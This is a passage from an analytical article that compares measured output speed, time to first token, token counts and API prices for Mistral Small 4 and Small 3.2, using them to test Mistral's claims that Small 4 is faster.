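The April figures come from two Dataconomy pages, *Mistral Small 4 (Non-reasoning)* (2026) and *Mistral Small 4 (Reasoning)* (2026), which repost Artificial Analysis' data. Their text matches Artificial Analysis' own pages almost exactly, so Dataconomy probably copied the numbers correctly. However, the header of Dataconomy's non-reasoning page gives a different speed, 157 tokens per second, without explanation. The later figures come directly from Artificial Analysis, in *Grok 4.3 vs Mistral Small 4*, *Mistral Small 4 (Reasoning)*, its October overview of Mistral's models and *Mistral Small 4 vs Qwen3.5 397B A17B*.

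With reasoning turned off, Small 4 became about 35 percent faster between April and November. The model was presumably the same throughout, so the gain must have come from a lighter load or from changes in how Mistral runs it, such as better software, different GPUs, or a more compact number format.

The model is also 6 to 18 percent faster with reasoning than without it on every date with both figures, although each token requires the same computation. Speculative decoding could explain this if reasoning text is easier to draft. Artificial Analysis notes that the technique makes speed depend on the kind of text, but Mistral hasn't said whether its service uses speculative decoding.

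On 20 November, Artificial Analysis estimated that Small 4 with reasoning takes 1.7 minutes per task, against a median of 4.6 minutes for open models of similar size. Most of this lead seems to come from generating fewer tokens. Small 4 generated 23.9 million tokens on the whole index, against a median of 63.8 million, and the times and token counts both differ by a factor of 2.7. This attribution is only approximate because the median time and median token count may come from different models. The estimate also counts failed tasks, so a model that gives up early on hard tasks would look fast. Small 4 scored 4 on the index, about the same as the median, while Mistral Large 4 scored 26.

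### Small 3.2 was faster in April

Dataconomy also reposted figures for Mistral Small 3.2, dated 2 April, when Mistral still offered both models on its API. Small 3.2 wrote 155 tokens per second, 29 percent more than Small 4 without reasoning, and its first token arrived sooner. Adding the time to first token to the time for writing 500 tokens gives the total for a typical answer:

| Model on Mistral's API, April 2026 | First token | Output speed | Writing 500 tokens | Total |
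|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small 3.2 | 0.57 s | 155.2 tokens/s | 3.22 s | 3.79 s |
| Small 4 without reasoning | 1.34 s | 120.3 tokens/s | 4.16 s | 5.50 s |

Small 4 took 45 percent longer than Small 3.2. To take 40 percent less time, it would have had to finish in 2.27 seconds. Even with Small 3.2's shorter wait for the first token, that would require generating about 290 tokens per second, well above any speed in the table of Small 4's results.

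Dataconomy's page headers also show Small 3.2 as faster, at 197 tokens per second to Small 4's 157, without explaining the figures. By late October, Small 4's output speed had passed Small 3.2's April speed, but it still took slightly longer to return 500 tokens, at 3.97 seconds in total.

A newer comparison on Mistral's service isn't possible. Artificial Analysis now times Small 3.2 only on another host, DeepInfra, where it runs in FP8. The original Small 3, which Mistral names in its claims, left the API even earlier, on 30 November 2025, more than three months before Small 4 came out.

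### Why the April figures don't settle Mistral's claims

Mistral's API may not use either of the two setups behind the company's speed claims. Mistral doesn't publish the GPUs, number format or batch sizes it uses for the API, and it could have run the two models under different conditions.

A model's speed depends heavily on its host. Artificial Analysis measured Mistral Large 3 at 138 tokens per second on Amazon's service, 84 on Mistral's and 69 on Microsoft's Azure. It lists Mistral Small 3.1 at 48.7 tokens per second on DeepInfra, less than a third of the speed that Small 3.2, which has the same architecture, reached on Mistral's API. vLLM describes a deployment of DeepSeek V3.2 that ran more than four times as fast as most hosts' versions. In each of these comparisons, the highest speed was at least twice the lowest, while the speeds of Small 3.2 and Small 4 in April differed by a factor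 of 1.29.

Load could explain the April result without any difference in hardware. The roofline calculation predicts that Small 4 will write more slowly than Small 3 for each user when texts are short and a batch has more than about six requests. Artificial Analysis' prompts were long enough for the compressed cache to help, but the requests sharing the server may have been much shorter. Small 4 was also three weeks old and may have had too few GPUs for the number of people trying it. In Park and colleagues' tests, a similar sparse model took 3.3 times as long per token when the load rose sixteenfold, so a slowdown of 29 percent doesn't require an unusual load.

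The longer wait for the first token also suggests that the way Mistral ran the service affected the measurements. By calculation, Small 4 should process a prompt of about 10,000 tokens faster than Small 3, but its first token arrived 0.77 seconds later than Small 3.2's. Queueing is a more likely cause of the delay than the model's computation.

The throughput claim could be true even if each customer gets a slower answer, and so could the claim of a 40 percent reduction on a lightly loaded server. But the April figures are evidence against reading these claims more broadly, to mean that anyone who switched from Small 3.2 to Small 4 would get answers sooner, because customers who switched on Mistral's own API that month probably waited longer.

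### How reasoning changes the wait

The time to the first answer token is how long a user waits for the answer to begin, after any reasoning text. On 20 November, Artificial Analysis listed this time as 1.61 seconds for Small 4 without reasoning and 14.53 seconds with it, a ninefold difference.

These waits vary from week to week. Two days later, Artificial Analysis measured 1.59 seconds without reasoning and 12.81 with it, and by 2 December the figures were 3.41 and 15.62. The wait without reasoning had more than doubled in ten days, so comparing two models on different dates can easily mislead. Reasoning still added more than 11 seconds on all three dates.

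The October figures show where the time goes in a 500-token answer:

| Small 4, late October | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 0.92 s | 0.90 s |
| Reasoning | None | 10.78 s |
| Writing the answer | 3.05 s | 2.69 s |
| Total | 3.97 s | 14.37 s |

At 186 tokens per second, 10.78 seconds corresponds to about 2,000 reasoning tokens. An earlier version of the *Benchmarking Methodology* assumed 2,000 for models whose reasoning Artificial Analysis hadn't yet measured, so the October total probably relies on that default. The November waits come from timing real requests and are similar in length, which suggests that the default was reasonable.

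Far fewer reasoning tokens would be enough to cancel the gain Mistral claims. Suppose Small 4 needs 40 percent less time per token than Small 3, and ignore the wait for the first token. In the time Small 3 takes to write a 500-token answer, Small 4 can write 500/0.6 = 833 tokens. If Small 4 writes more than 333 reasoning tokens before an answer of the same length, it finishes later. Even with the full theoretical speedup of 3.8 times for a single request, the limit would be 1,400 reasoning tokens.

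The token counts in Dataconomy's April reposts show the effect over a whole benchmark. The next table divides each count by the model's output speed, as if it had worked through the index one request at a time:

| April 2026 | Tokens written | Writing time | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small 3.2 | 4.5 million | 8 hours | 15.1 |
| Small 4 without reasoning | 3.9 million | 9 hours | 18.6 |
| Small 4 with reasoning | 52 million | 102 hours | 26.9 |

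(The scores come from an older version of the index and aren't comparable with those from November.)

Without reasoning, Small 4 wrote 13 percent fewer tokens than Small 3.2, which offset more than half of the delay from its slower speed. With reasoning, it wrote 13 times as many tokens as it did without. The choice of mode therefore affects waiting time far more than the choice of model. Reasoning's higher score may be worth the wait, and users can choose the mode for each request.

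### What the prices show

Mistral AI charges $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for Small 4. Small 3.2 cost $0.10 and $0.30 on the same service, according to Dataconomy. A request with a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer therefore costs 0.18 cents with Small 4, 57 percent more than the 0.115 cents for Small 3.2. If Small 4 also writes 2,000 reasoning tokens, which count as output, the cost rises to 0.30 cents.

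A price increase is weak evidence against the throughput claim. If Small 4 completed three times as many requests on the same hardware, the hardware cost per request would fall by two-thirds, but a company's prices also depend on demand, competitors and the quality of the model. Small 4 scores higher than Small 3.2 and adds a reasoning mode, so Mistral may be able to charge more for it.

Prices for a single model also differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Small 3.2 API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists DeepInfra's prices for Small 3.2 as $0.075 and $0.20, a quarter and a third less than Mistral charged. Amazon and Azure both charge about twice as much as Mistral for Large 3, even though Amazon's version is the fastest of the three and Azure's is the slowest. Mistral's *Pricing* lists a 50 percent discount for batch processing and up to 90 percent off for input that the service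 has already stored. These discounts probably reflect lower costs, but the savings come from how customers use a model, not from its architecture.

The research group Epoch AI likewise cautions that prices don't necessarily reflect the cost of running a model. It notes that OpenAI charges extra for very long prompts while Anthropic keeps one rate, even though their models accept prompts of similar length. Mistral could be earning a larger margin on Small 4 than on Small 3.2, or paying for more GPUs per customer, and either would fit the published prices. If the sparse design reduced Mistral's costs, the company hasn't passed the saving on as a lower price per token.
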